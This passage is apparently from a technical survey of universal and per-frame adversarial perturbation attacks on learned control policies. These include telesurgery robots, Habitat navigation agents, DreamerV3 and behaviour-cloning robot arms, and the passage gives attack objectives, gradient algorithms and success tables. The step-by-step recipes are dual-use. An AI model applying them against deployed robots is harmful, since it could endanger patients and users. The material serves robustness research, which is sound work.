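*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of attack on a surgical robot, using foam and artificial tissue. The robot's policies were of three types and had learned from an operator's demonstrations. The tasks were debridement (removing damaged tissue) and suturing. The attacker tried to make the policy output its normal action plus a constant shift at one joint.

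The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded, and how far each attack moved the joint in the intended direction, as a percentage of its normal movement. Negative values mean that it moved the wrong way:

| Task and policy | Successes, no attack | Successes, fixed | Shift, fixed | Shift, new for each frame | Shift, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 9 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
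| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 5 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| Debridement, π₀ | 7 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Suturing, π₀ | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The fixed perturbation made the robot fail much more often but barely steered it. In suturing with the ACT policy, for example, every trial failed, but the perturbation moved the joint by only 0.1% in the intended direction. So a failed task is poor evidence that an attacker controls the robot.

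The generator steered best in all six cases, but it had no hard limit on the size of its changes. Jin and colleagues only encouraged it to produce changes that look like natural shifts in brightness or contrast. The per-input attack, which computes a new perturbation for every frame, had a hard limit, as the fixed perturbation did, and it steered four of the six policies slightly the wrong way. The fixed perturbation's weak steering therefore can't be due only to its being fixed.

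## Indoor navigation: computing the perturbation for an agent that moves

Most of the fixed perturbations for Atari agents were computed in the same way as those for classifiers, by maximising the fooling rate on recorded inputs. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong objective for an agent. The attacker wants the episode to fail, and once the attack starts to work, the agent no longer sees the recorded frames.

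Their victims were simulated robots that find their way through buildings. These agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that the policy sets, so Ying and colleagues first adapted the classifier recipe to such policies:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\pi(a^*\mid s+\delta)\big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, d^π is the distribution of states in undisturbed runs, and a* is the action to which the policy π assigns the highest probability in state s. The method makes this action as improbable as possible, averaged over the recording. For a policy that always takes its most probable action, this is the same as maximising the fooling rate.

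### The disturbed decision process

The usual model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward R(s, a) and a discount γ. Ying and colleagues add the perturbation to this list and call the result a δ-MDP. Each step goes as follows:

1. The true state is s.
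2. The agent sees s + δ and draws its action from π(a | s + δ).
3. The next state and the reward depend on that action and on the true state s.

The perturbation therefore changes what the agent sees but leaves the walls and doors where they are. The attacked agent behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent that has a different policy, π_δ(a | s) = π(a | s + δ), so the standard results about policies apply to it. The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives this policy the lowest return:

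$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J_\delta(\pi),\qquad J_\delta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta)$$

The attacker in a δ-MDP must use the same perturbation for the whole episode, whereas the SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues lets the attacker choose a different one for every state.

### An example with two perturbations

This invented example shows how a perturbation with a lower fooling rate can do more harm. At each step, an agent is either on its path or off it. Wherever the agent is, a fooled action puts it off the path at the next step, and a correct action puts it on the path. Perturbation A fools the agent in 90% of on-path states and in no off-path states. Perturbation B fools it in 60% of each.

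Let x be the long-run share of time that the agent spends off the path. The agent is off the path after a step if the perturbation has just fooled it, so

$$x=(1-x)\,p_{\text{on}}+x\,p_{\text{off}}$$

where p_on and p_off are the fooling rates in the two kinds of state. For A, this gives x = 0.9 / 1.9, and for B, x = 0.6.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate on frames from undisturbed runs | 90% | 60% |
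| Share of time off the path under attack | 47% | 60% |

An undisturbed agent never leaves the path, so recordings of its runs contain only on-path frames, and the classifier recipe applied to those frames yields A. But once A has driven the agent off the path, the agent reaches states where A has no effect.

The attacker could correct the mistake by recording the agent under attack from A. About 47% of the frames would be off the path. On this recording, A would fool the agent 47% of the time and B 60%, so the attacker would switch to B.

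The example treats every fooled action as equally bad. In a real building, a wrong turn in an open room may add two steps to the agent's path, while one at a doorway may send it into another part of the building.

### The disturbed policy gradient

Ying and colleagues derived a formula that takes account of both problems. It gives the direction in which a small change to δ raises the return fastest, and the attacker moves the opposite way:

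$$\nabla_\delta J_\delta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\delta},\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)}\Big[Q^{\pi}_{\delta}(s,a)\;\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\Big]$$

The gradient of log π(a | s + δ) shows how to change each pixel value to make action a more probable in state s. Computing it requires white-box access.

Q_δ(s, a) is the agent's expected return after it takes action a in state s, if the perturbation stays in place for the rest of the episode. It weights each action's contribution to the gradient. Moving against the gradient makes actions with a high Q_δ less probable and actions with a low Q_δ more probable. Only the differences in Q_δ between actions in the same state affect the gradient, because the action probabilities add up to 1. If every action in a state has the same expected return, the attacker gains nothing by fooling the agent there, and the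 state contributes nothing to the average.

The states come from d_δ, the distribution of states that the disturbed agent visits, with later steps weighted less. This is because a change to δ alters the action in the current state and, since the same perturbation is still there, the actions in all later states. Ying and colleagues write the gradient of a state's value as the immediate effect plus γ times the average gradient at the next state. The disturbed agent's action determines that next state. Expanding the gradient at each next state in the same way leaves one immediate effect for each state along the disturbed agent's route, so states that only an undisturbed agent would reach don't appear.

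The factor 1/(1 − γ) only scales the result.

The formula contains no derivative of the building or the simulator, even though δ changes the agent's route. The attacker only has to run the agent with δ applied, record what happens and take gradients of the policy.

The classifier recipe is a special case. Drawing the states from undisturbed runs and setting Q to 1 for the victim's preferred action and 0 for all others gives the same gradient, up to scale. In effect, the recipe assumes that the attack won't change where the agent goes and that every departure from the preferred action is equally bad for the agent.

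Neither method is guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the return can have many local minima. The formula also assumes that the policy depends only on the current observation, but the victims in the experiments had a memory of earlier frames.

### Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP

To use the formula, an attacker needs states from the disturbed agent and an estimate of Q_δ. Ying and colleagues propose two methods, both of which start with δ at zero. In each round, the attacker runs the victim with the current perturbation for one or more episodes and then updates the perturbation.

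Reward UAP estimates Q_δ by adding up the rewards that the agent actually received from that step onwards:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k-\alpha\sum_i\sum_{t}\hat R^{\,i}_t\;\nabla_{\delta}\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t+\delta_k),\qquad \hat R^{\,i}_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}r^i_{t'}$$

Here i numbers the episodes and α is the step size. The total from a single episode depends heavily on chance, so the estimate is noisy. The attacker can use the victim's own Q function instead, but this gives the return for an agent that acts undisturbed after the current action, so it can inaccurately reflect how much an action matters under attack. With perturbation A in the path example, it would overestimate the return lost by leaving the path, because an agent that stayed on the path would probably be fooled at the next step anyway.

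Trajectory UAP needs less information. It ignores the rewards and only asks whether the agent reached its goal:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k-\alpha\sum_i g_i\sum_{t}\gamma^{\,T-t}\;\nabla_{\delta}\log\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t+\delta_k)$$

g_i is 1 if episode i ended at the goal and 0 if not, and T is the episode's last step. The update makes the actions of successful episodes less probable, especially those shortly before the goal. With a γ of 0.99, an action 100 steps before the end has about 37% of the weight of the last one. Failed episodes don't affect the update, so the method learns only from episodes in which the attack hasn't worked yet.

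All three methods need the victim's gradients, but they differ in what else the attacker must have:

| Method | Runs it uses | What the attacker must know about them |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier recipe | Undisturbed | The victim's preferred action in each frame |
| Reward UAP | Disturbed | The reward at every step, or the victim's Q function |
| Trajectory UAP | Disturbed | Whether the agent reached the goal |

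An attacker needs only an old recording and the weights to use the classifier recipe. The other two methods require a simulator, or a real robot that the attacker can run repeatedly under attack.

In the published algorithm, both methods scale the perturbation to exactly the permitted norm only once, at the end. The perturbation may therefore be weaker or stronger during the runs than in the final attack, so the agent may visit different states.

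### The navigation task

The experiments used Habitat (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), a simulator for training virtual robots in realistic indoor scenes. In its PointGoal task, an agent starts at a random place in an unfamiliar building and has to reach given coordinates without a map. It can turn left or right by 10 degrees, move forward by 25 centimetres, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 500 actions. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal minus a small penalty for time, with a bonus on arrival.

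Ying and colleagues attacked two agents that came with Habitat, both trained with PPO. One had a colour camera and the other a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in view. The attack changed only the image from the camera or sensor. Agents of this type also have an ideal GPS and compass, which always give the goal's location but don't show what is in the way.

The researchers limited the l-2 norm so that the root-mean-square change per value was 0.5 for the camera and 0.03 for the depth sensor. They don't give the pixel scale. If camera values ran from 0 to 255, the change would be about a tenth of what the 2016 l-2 budget allowed for photographs, but if they ran from 0 to 1, it would be half the full range and impossible to miss. The researchers also didn't test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage such noise would have done.

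They tested the attacks on 100 episodes in Habitat's own test scenes, 994 in Gibson and 495 in Matterport3D. The last two are collections of scanned buildings, and those in Matterport3D are larger. Every method computed its perturbation from only five episodes. The table shows how often the agents still reached the goal, in per cent:

| Agent and scenes | No attack | Classifier recipe | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
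|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, Habitat test scenes | 52 | 13 | 16 | 5 |
| Camera, Gibson | 83 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Camera, Matterport3D | 51 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Depth, Habitat test scenes | 93 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 92 | 44 | 9 | 5 |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

One fixed perturbation made these agents fail in multiple buildings, even though views vary much more between rooms than between frames of an Atari game.

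Savva and colleagues also trained a blind agent, which had the GPS and compass but no image. It reached the goal in 62% of episodes in Gibson and 35% in Matterport3D, partly by following walls. Most of the attacked agents did far worse, which suggests that the perturbation did more than deprive them of useful information. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the blind agent had learned to manage without images, and an agent trained with a camera might do as badly as the attacked agents if its images went blank.

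One attacked agent finished an episode with a return of −14.38. The time penalty in Savva and colleagues' formula is 0.01 per step, or at most 5 per episode. If the same formula applied here, the agent ended up more than nine metres further from the goal than where it started.

These victim agents are now dated. *DD-PPO* (2019) trained navigators on 2.5 billion frames, and *Simple but Effective* (2021) describes the task with ideal sensors as solved, citing a success rate of 99.6% for an agent with a depth sensor. The experiments don't show whether such agents are harder to fool.

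### How far the results support the theory

The clearest gain was for the depth agent in Gibson, which still succeeded in 44% of episodes with the classifier recipe but only 5% with Trajectory UAP. With 994 episodes, chance in the test episodes can't explain a difference that large. The agent's routes also became much less efficient. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends success weighted by path length (SPL) as the main measure of navigation. SPL multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken. It fell from 0.84 to 0.30 with the classifier recipe and to 0.02 with Trajectory UAP.

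Elsewhere, the classifier recipe did nearly as well or slightly better. In three of the six tests, it cut the success rate to 5% or less, which left the new methods little room to lower it further. Reward UAP gave a lower success rate than the recipe in three tests and a higher one in the other three. Ying and colleagues write that Trajectory UAP was the best method on all measures in almost all the Gibson and Matterport3D tests, but this is true only of the depth agent.

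The results fit the theory better when measured by return, which in theory the attacker should minimise. Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP each produced a lower return than the classifier recipe in five of the six tests. The camera agent in Matterport3D shows how success rate and return can rank attacks differently. Under the classifier recipe, it never reached the goal, but its average return was slightly positive, at 0.24, so it must have ended up somewhat closer to the goal on average. Under Reward UAP, it succeeded in 1% of episodes, but its average return was lower, at −2.54.

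These results are a weak test of whether states should come from disturbed runs, because they rely on only five episodes. The algorithm divides the episodes equally among its rounds, so it ran either one round of five episodes or five rounds of one, and the paper doesn't say which. If it ran one round, every episode was undisturbed, because δ starts at zero, and the gain in Gibson came entirely from weighting the actions differently.

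Ying and colleagues also varied the number of episodes for the depth agent in the Habitat test scenes. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Episodes used | Classifier recipe | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 51 | 43 | 45 |
| 15 | 49 | 16 | 47 |

More data did not improve the classifier recipe, as one would expect if it was optimising the wrong quantity. Reward UAP improved greatly, which Ying and colleagues attribute to a more accurate estimate of the gradient. This is the best evidence in the paper for the theory, although the drop to 16% comes from a single perturbation tested on 100 episodes. The researchers don't report repeated runs, so a different 15 episodes might have produced a much weaker perturbation. Trajectory UAP hardly improved, perhaps because it discards the failed episodes.

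Even a reliable gain wouldn't show which part of the theory is responsible, because each new method changes both the source of the states and the weight of each action. Testing the classifier objective on disturbed runs, or the reward weighting on undisturbed ones, would have separated the two effects. The paper doesn't report fooling rates, so it is unknown whether the more harmful perturbations fooled the agents less often on clean recordings, as in the path example.

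### Evidence from other attacks

Per-input attacks allow a cleaner test of whether it is better to aim for a low return. Such an attack computes each perturbation during the episode, so it always works on the states that the disturbed agent has actually reached. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, compared two attacks of this kind on PPO agents that control simulated bodies. One changes the agent's action as much as possible at every step. The other is a neural network that they trained by reinforcement learning to make the agent's return as low as possible. With the same budget for both attacks, the average returns over 50 episodes were:

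| Simulated body | No attack | Largest change of action | Trained to lower the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | −660 |

The trained attack did more damage in every case, and it made the last two bodies move backwards. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several settings and reported the most damaging one. But the differences are large enough to support the claim that the biggest change in an agent's actions isn't the most harmful one.

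*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) attacks agents that navigate by written directions. It adds one hazy pattern, like dust on a lens, to every frame of an episode. It computes a new pattern for each set of directions, so the pattern is universal only across frames. The attack runs the agent with many candidate patterns, without using the agent's gradients, and keeps those that score best on one of two objectives. One objective combines how far the agent ends up from its goal with how inefficient its route is. The other is how close the agent comes to choosing a wrong action at each step. An attack counts as successful if the agent fails an episode that it completes with clean images.

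On HAMT, a transformer-based navigator, patterns chosen by the outcome alone succeeded in 30.9% of cases, compared with 23.4% for random search. Patterns chosen by the individual actions succeeded in 45.7% (43 of 94), and patterns chosen by both succeeded in 47.9% (45 of 94), so considering the outcome as well as the actions added almost nothing.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because Li and Jiang measured the actions along the disturbed agent's own route. The return may be the right goal for the attacker but a poor guide for the search. Li and Jiang explain that the outcome often stays the same from one candidate to the next, especially on short routes, and when it does, it gives the search no direction.

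The most direct test of where the states should come from involves robot arms. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make a robot carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Earlier attacks fit a fixed perturbation to recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task. Their method, TRACO, runs the robot under the current perturbation, determines what the robot should do in the states it actually reaches, and updates the perturbation to match. Ross and colleagues had similarly proposed, for imitation learning, collecting the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets itself into.

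In one scene that Ye and colleagues examined closely, three perturbations fitted to recordings reproduced the recorded actions more accurately than TRACO's did. But when the robot ran, all three failed and TRACO's succeeded. This is the same reversal as in the path example, though one scene isn't enough to tell how common it is.

Even so, fixed perturbations for robots still often come from recordings. Jin and colleagues used the surgical robot's training data, and *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) does the same for policies that imitate demonstrations. An attacker can obtain a recording much more easily than a robot to run repeatedly, and the Habitat results suggest that a perturbation computed from recordings is often enough to make an agent fail.

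## An agent with memory: DreamerV3

The theory behind *Consistent Attack* assumes the agent acts only on what it currently sees. Many agents also have a memory, so a perturbation can keep affecting them after the perturbed frame has gone. A DQN has the simplest kind of memory, since it takes in its last four frames. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023), instead keeps a running internal state with no fixed limit on how far back it reaches. With a single configuration, it learned more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

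### How a frame enters the internal state

DreamerV3 is built around a world model, a network that learns to predict future observations and rewards. The internal state has two parts: h, a summary of the past, and z, a compact code for the current frame. Each step goes as follows:

1. The previous summary, code and action produce the new summary: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. The encoder reads the new frame x together with this summary and produces the code: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
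3. The policy network, called the actor, draws an action from the complete state: $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$.

The actor and the critic learn from short sequences that the world model imagines. During play, however, the agent doesn't plan ahead.

A perturbed frame enters at step 2, where it alters the code and can therefore alter the action immediately. The code and action then feed into the next summary, so the effect may persist even if the next frame is clean.

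In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) used small perturbations to push the internal state of a Dreamer variant towards the state for a different scene. They also proved that a good predictor can't make up for a bad encoder. If the encoder gives the same code to perturbed views of two situations where the same action would lead to different outcomes, no predictor can be right about both. Training the encoder against perturbations made all four families of world models they studied significantly more robust.

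### A fixed perturbation against per-frame attacks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues included a fixed perturbation in the *CIVA* experiments. They trained a separate DreamerV3 agent for each of three tasks: making a simulated two-legged figure walk, playing Pong, and surviving in Crafter, an open-ended game that rewards achievements. The agents saw colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. Every attack had white-box access and an l-infinity budget of 24 out of 255. Attacks started at step 200 of an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

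To compute the fixed perturbation, the researchers used recorded clean frames and maximised the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities move. Four baselines computed a new perturbation for every frame:

- MAD, the attack by Zhang and colleagues that changes the action as much as possible, also maximises the KL divergence.
- DAPGD uses another measure of the distance between action probabilities.
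- PA-AD trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return.
- Illusory also tries to keep the altered frame close to what a predictor would expect.

The table gives the average returns, with the researchers' own method, also called CIVA, in the last row:

| Attack | Walking | Drop in walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952.25 | – | 21 | 10.1 |
| Fixed perturbation | 730.86 | 23.25% | 18 | 7.1 |
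| MAD | 934.71 | 1.84% | 7 | 8.1 |
| PA-AD | 786.75 | 17.38% | 17 | 8.1 |
| Illusory | 795.13 | 16.50% | 16 | 8.1 |
| DAPGD | 773.33 | 18.79% | 19 | 9.1 |
| CIVA | 703.97 | 26.07% | 3 | 7.1 |

The fixed perturbation did more damage than all four per-frame baselines in walking and Crafter, but in Pong it lowered the agent's score by only three points. In Crafter, the fixed perturbation and CIVA each reduced the score by about 30%.

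In Crafter, these two attacks also changed the agent's action probabilities the least. The KL divergence was 0.31 for the fixed perturbation and 0.33 for CIVA, compared with 1.84 for MAD and 1.96 for DAPGD, which did less harm. This agrees with the navigation evidence that the largest change in an agent's actions isn't necessarily the most damaging.

The returns include the 200 steps before the attack, so they understate its effect. If the walker earns its reward evenly, the fixed perturbation removed about 29% of what it would otherwise have earned during the attack, and CIVA removed about 33%. In Pong, an agent that wins 21 points at a steady rate in at most 1,000 steps would be at least four points ahead by step 200. A final score of 3 therefore suggests that CIVA reduced the agent to roughly even play, not to the near-total defeats seen with DQNs.

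The experiment is also small and covers only one family of agents. Each figure is an average over five random seeds with one episode each, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much the episodes varied. All the Pong averages are whole numbers, and the Crafter averages differ only by whole points, which would be surprising if the five episodes had varied much. With so little data, the difference between 23% and 26% in walking could easily be due to chance.

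### A subspace drawn from the critic

CIVA lies between a fixed perturbation and a per-frame one. Before the attack, Wang and colleagues ran the agent undisturbed and computed a separate perturbation for each of 600 frames, using eight gradient steps to lower the critic's estimate of the return. They put these perturbations in a matrix and found its 32 strongest directions (the top singular vectors), which accounted for more than 95% of its spectral energy. This resembles the shared subspace proposed for image classifiers, except that the directions come from the critic instead of the decision boundary.

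During the attack, the 32 patterns stay fixed, and only the mixture changes:

$$\delta_t = V\alpha_t, \qquad \alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^*$$

V contains the patterns, and α gives the amount of each. For every frame, the attack starts from the previous mixture and takes eight more gradient steps to find α*, the mixture that lowers the critic's estimate. It then moves only a quarter of the way to α*. In walking, the average pixel value of the perturbation changed by 0.65 out of 255 from one frame to the next, compared with 9 to 20 for the per-frame baselines. CIVA still isn't universal, because the attacker needs the current frame and the agent's gradients throughout the episode.

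The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method on the walking task:

| Version | Drop in reward | Change per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 26.07% | 0.65 |
| Random 32-dimensional subspace | 6.90% | 0.84 |
| All pixels, without subspace or smoothing | 12.61% | 3.24 |
| Without smoothing | 26.84% | 1.75 |
| Predicted reward in place of the critic | 4.84% | 0.54 |

The choice of subspace matters, since a random one of the same size made the attack much weaker. The drop was slightly larger without smoothing, so smoothing didn't make the attack stronger. The slow variation makes the perturbation less noticeable, but the results don't show that it causes the damage. They don't rule out some benefit from consistency either, because the version without smoothing still changed fairly slowly.

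Searching all the pixels did worse, even though that search could have found any perturbation in the subspace. Eight gradient steps may be too few to optimise 12,288 values. CIVA carries its progress over from frame to frame, and the fixed perturbation is optimised at length before the episode, so part of their advantage may come from a longer search.

Attacking through the critic worked much better here than on the PPO walkers that Zhang and colleagues tested, where it did no more damage than random changes. One plausible reason is that DreamerV3's actor and critic take the same internal state as input. A perturbation that changes this state to lower the critic's value estimate also changes the actor's input.

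### How a constant push can build up

A simple example shows why constancy might help against an agent with memory. Let x be the error in one component of the internal state, and d the push from the current perturbation:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x - 0.5d$$

Each step halves the old error and adds a new push. If d is always 1, x goes from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, and approaches −1. If d alternates between 1 and −1, each push largely cancels the one before, and x settles into swinging between 1/3 and −1/3. A longer memory increases the contrast. If the update is 0.9x − 0.1d, the constant push still drives x toward −1, while the alternating push moves it only about 0.05 either way.

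This is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues explain their data more generally, arguing that the internal state dilutes isolated, rapidly changing perturbations, but they don't report how the state changed under each attack.

The example also assumes that the same pattern always pushes the state in the same direction. In DreamerV3, the effect of a pattern depends on the frame and the current summary, so a fixed pattern can push in different directions at different times. A per-frame attack could in principle change its pattern to keep the push constant, which would make it at least as effective as the fixed pattern.

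Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive a similar sum for Dreamer-type agents in *ARB4WM*. To a first approximation, the change in the agent's output is the sum of the effects of all the perturbations so far, each carried forward through the memory. In the example, the latest push has a weight of −1/2, the one before it −1/4, and so on, halving each time. Over many steps, the weighted pushes add up to about −1 if every push is 1, and to about −1/3 if the pushes alternate between 1 and −1 and the latest is 1.

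Their experiments tested how the timing of per-frame attacks affects the damage. The table shows results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of their four agents overall, on four simulated control tasks. The scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2 | 51.5 |
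| First half of the episode | 93.5 | 71.2 |
| Second half of the episode | 93.6 | 78.2 |
| Every second frame | 92.2 | 74.0 |
| Every fourth frame | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| Every sixth frame | 96.2 | 95.3 |

Attacking every frame lowered the score by about 40 points more than noise did. Attacking every fourth frame lowered it by only 2 points more than noise, far less than a quarter of the full effect. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that clean frames partly restore the internal state. Any attack that perturbs every frame leaves no clean frames, whether or not the perturbation is fixed.

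Memory may not be the only cause. A simulated body can recover when one action in four is bad, even if its controller has no memory. Attacks in the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks in the second half, which the researchers attribute to errors stored in the internal state. But an early attack can also do more damage by leaving the body in a bad position.

### Stronger per-frame attacks

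The fixed perturbation's lead in walking would mean more if the per-frame attacks had been strong. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, searched automatically for good attack settings against DreamerV3. They measured the drop as

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

where J is the average return. On the same walking task, their best per-frame attack reached a D of 0.447, or a loss of about 45%, with a budget of only 10 out of 255. That is far more than CIVA's 26%, or the estimated 33% after allowing for its late start, with less than half the budget.

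The size of the drop depended heavily on the settings. Random settings gave a drop of only 3.4% in walking, close to MAD's 1.84% in the other study. The low figures for the per-frame baselines may therefore be due more to poor settings than to a general weakness of changing the perturbation with each frame.

The printed procedures for MAD and DAPGD also start from a perturbation of zero, where the distance they maximise is zero and its gradient gives no direction. Randomness in the agent's internal state may move the search away from zero, but it is still a poor starting point. The procedure for the fixed perturbation has the same problem when it uses the KL divergence, so all three attacks may be weaker than they could be.

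In Pong, the best attack found by Guo and colleagues had a D of 1.97, again with a budget of 10 out of 255. For an agent that normally scores 19, this would mean a score of about −20. Even randomly chosen settings gave 1.94. DreamerV3's memory doesn't protect it in Pong, although these attacks computed a new perturbation for each frame and may have started earlier in the episode.

### Why the Pong results aren't comparable

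The fixed perturbation cost DreamerV3 only three points in Pong, whereas a DQN lost almost every point under a budget about one ninth as large. It is tempting to credit the memory for this, but the experiments with Tekgul and colleagues' DQN differed in many other ways:

| | DQN | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input at each step | Four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels | One colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the internal state |
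| Choice of action | Highest Q-value | Drawn from the actor's probabilities |
| Frames used to compute the perturbation | Critical states from one episode | Clean frames, with no selection described |
| Objective | Change the preferred action, using DeepFool | Change the action probabilities, using the KL divergence |
| Start of the attack | Start of the episode | Step 200 |
| Episodes per result | 10 | 5 |

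The objective could matter a great deal, because the average KL divergence gives no extra weight to states where the choice of action is critical. Wang and colleagues gave their baseline the earlier attack's name but reimplemented it with this different loss, so its weak result in Pong is little evidence of how the original method would do against DreamerV3.

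## Robot arms trained by imitation

DreamerV3 and most of the game-playing agents learned from rewards. Robot arms often learn by imitation instead, so an attacker has no critic or reward to work with. But every recorded frame comes with the demonstrator's action, which the attacker can treat as the correct label.

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five imitation methods in this way in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Attacks On Modern Behavior Cloning Policies*. Some versions of the paper are titled *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, and the latest revision dates from October 2026. The simulated arm had three tasks. It picks up a 4-centimetre cube in Lift, moves a drink can from a large bin into a smaller one in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. An earlier version also includes Push-T, in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target.

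### Five ways to imitate

All five methods learn from the same kind of recording, but each has its own training loss. The attack on a policy increases the loss used to train it.

- Plain behaviour cloning maps each observation directly to an action. Its loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and outputs a mixture of several bell curves over actions, so it can represent more than one good way to do the task. The attack makes the demonstrator's action less probable under this mixture.
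- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns an energy function that should be low for actions the demonstrator would take. To act, it draws 1,024 random candidates and repeatedly narrows them down to those with low energy. The attack raises the energy of the demonstrator's action relative to random alternatives.
- Diffusion Policy starts from a random sequence of 16 future actions and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the camera images. The arm carries out the first eight actions, and then the policy plans again. The attack increases the error in the network's estimate of the noise.
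- VQ-BET translates short stretches of movement into codes from a fixed list and uses a transformer to predict the next codes. The attack makes the correct codes less likely.

### The attack

With L as the method's own loss and D as the set of demonstrations, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[L\big(\pi(s+\delta),\,a\big)\Big]$$

Here a is the demonstrator's action for the images s. The algorithm is the same for all five methods:

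1. Start with δ at zero.
2. Add δ to every recorded image, cut off values outside the valid range, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Add up these gradients over all the demonstrations.
4. Move every value of δ by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of the total, keep it within the budget, and return to step 2.

The 2016 algorithm pushed one photograph at a time over a decision boundary. Continuous actions have no such boundary, so this version takes FGSM-like steps for the whole dataset at once. It never runs the robot, so it fits the perturbation to states from successful demonstrations rather than the states the arm reaches when perturbed.

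For Diffusion Policy, the attack targets single denoising steps instead of following the gradient through the whole chain. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) compared the two approaches using per-frame perturbations. Following the gradient through the whole chain took about 70 seconds per attack and left the policy's success rate on the Lift task at 100%. Attacking single steps took about 1.8 seconds and reduced it to 62%.

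Kalra and colleagues limited the perturbation to an l-infinity norm of 0.0625 (16/256) on a scale from 0 to 1, for both the front and wrist cameras. This is about 1.6 times the usual limit for photographs. The policies also receive the arm's position and the gripper's state as numbers, which the attack does not change.

### Success rates with full access

Each white-box result comes from 150 runs, with 50 random starting positions for each of three seeds. In the 2026 revision, the success rate of plain behaviour cloning on Lift fell from 97% to 7% under attack. Diffusion Policy fell from 100% to 47% on Lift and from 97% to 0% on Can. IBC fell only from 76% to 69% on Lift.

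The earlier version reports even more damage at the same budget. Its success rates, in per cent without and with the perturbation, were:

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 94 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 65 → 10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 98 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 82 → 0 | 69 → 9 |
| IBC | 77 → 71 | 7 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 72 → 57 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 99 → 0 | 89 → 25 |
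| VQ-BET | 100 → 0 | 96 → 0 | 59 → 0 | 62 → 8 |

The 10% for LSTM-GMM on Can is almost certainly a misprint for 100%, since the same paper gives 94% for this policy under random noise. Push-T scores measure how much of the target the block covers, so they rarely reach zero.

Diffusion Policy's result on Lift differs most between the versions, at 0% in one and 47% in the other. The budget is the same, and chance can't explain a gap that size over 150 runs, so the policies or the details of the optimisation must have changed. As with the reruns of the 2016 experiment, the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern, which is that a single perturbation, computed without running the robot, made most of these policies fail almost every time. Even at a quarter of the budget, every method except IBC got substantially worse.

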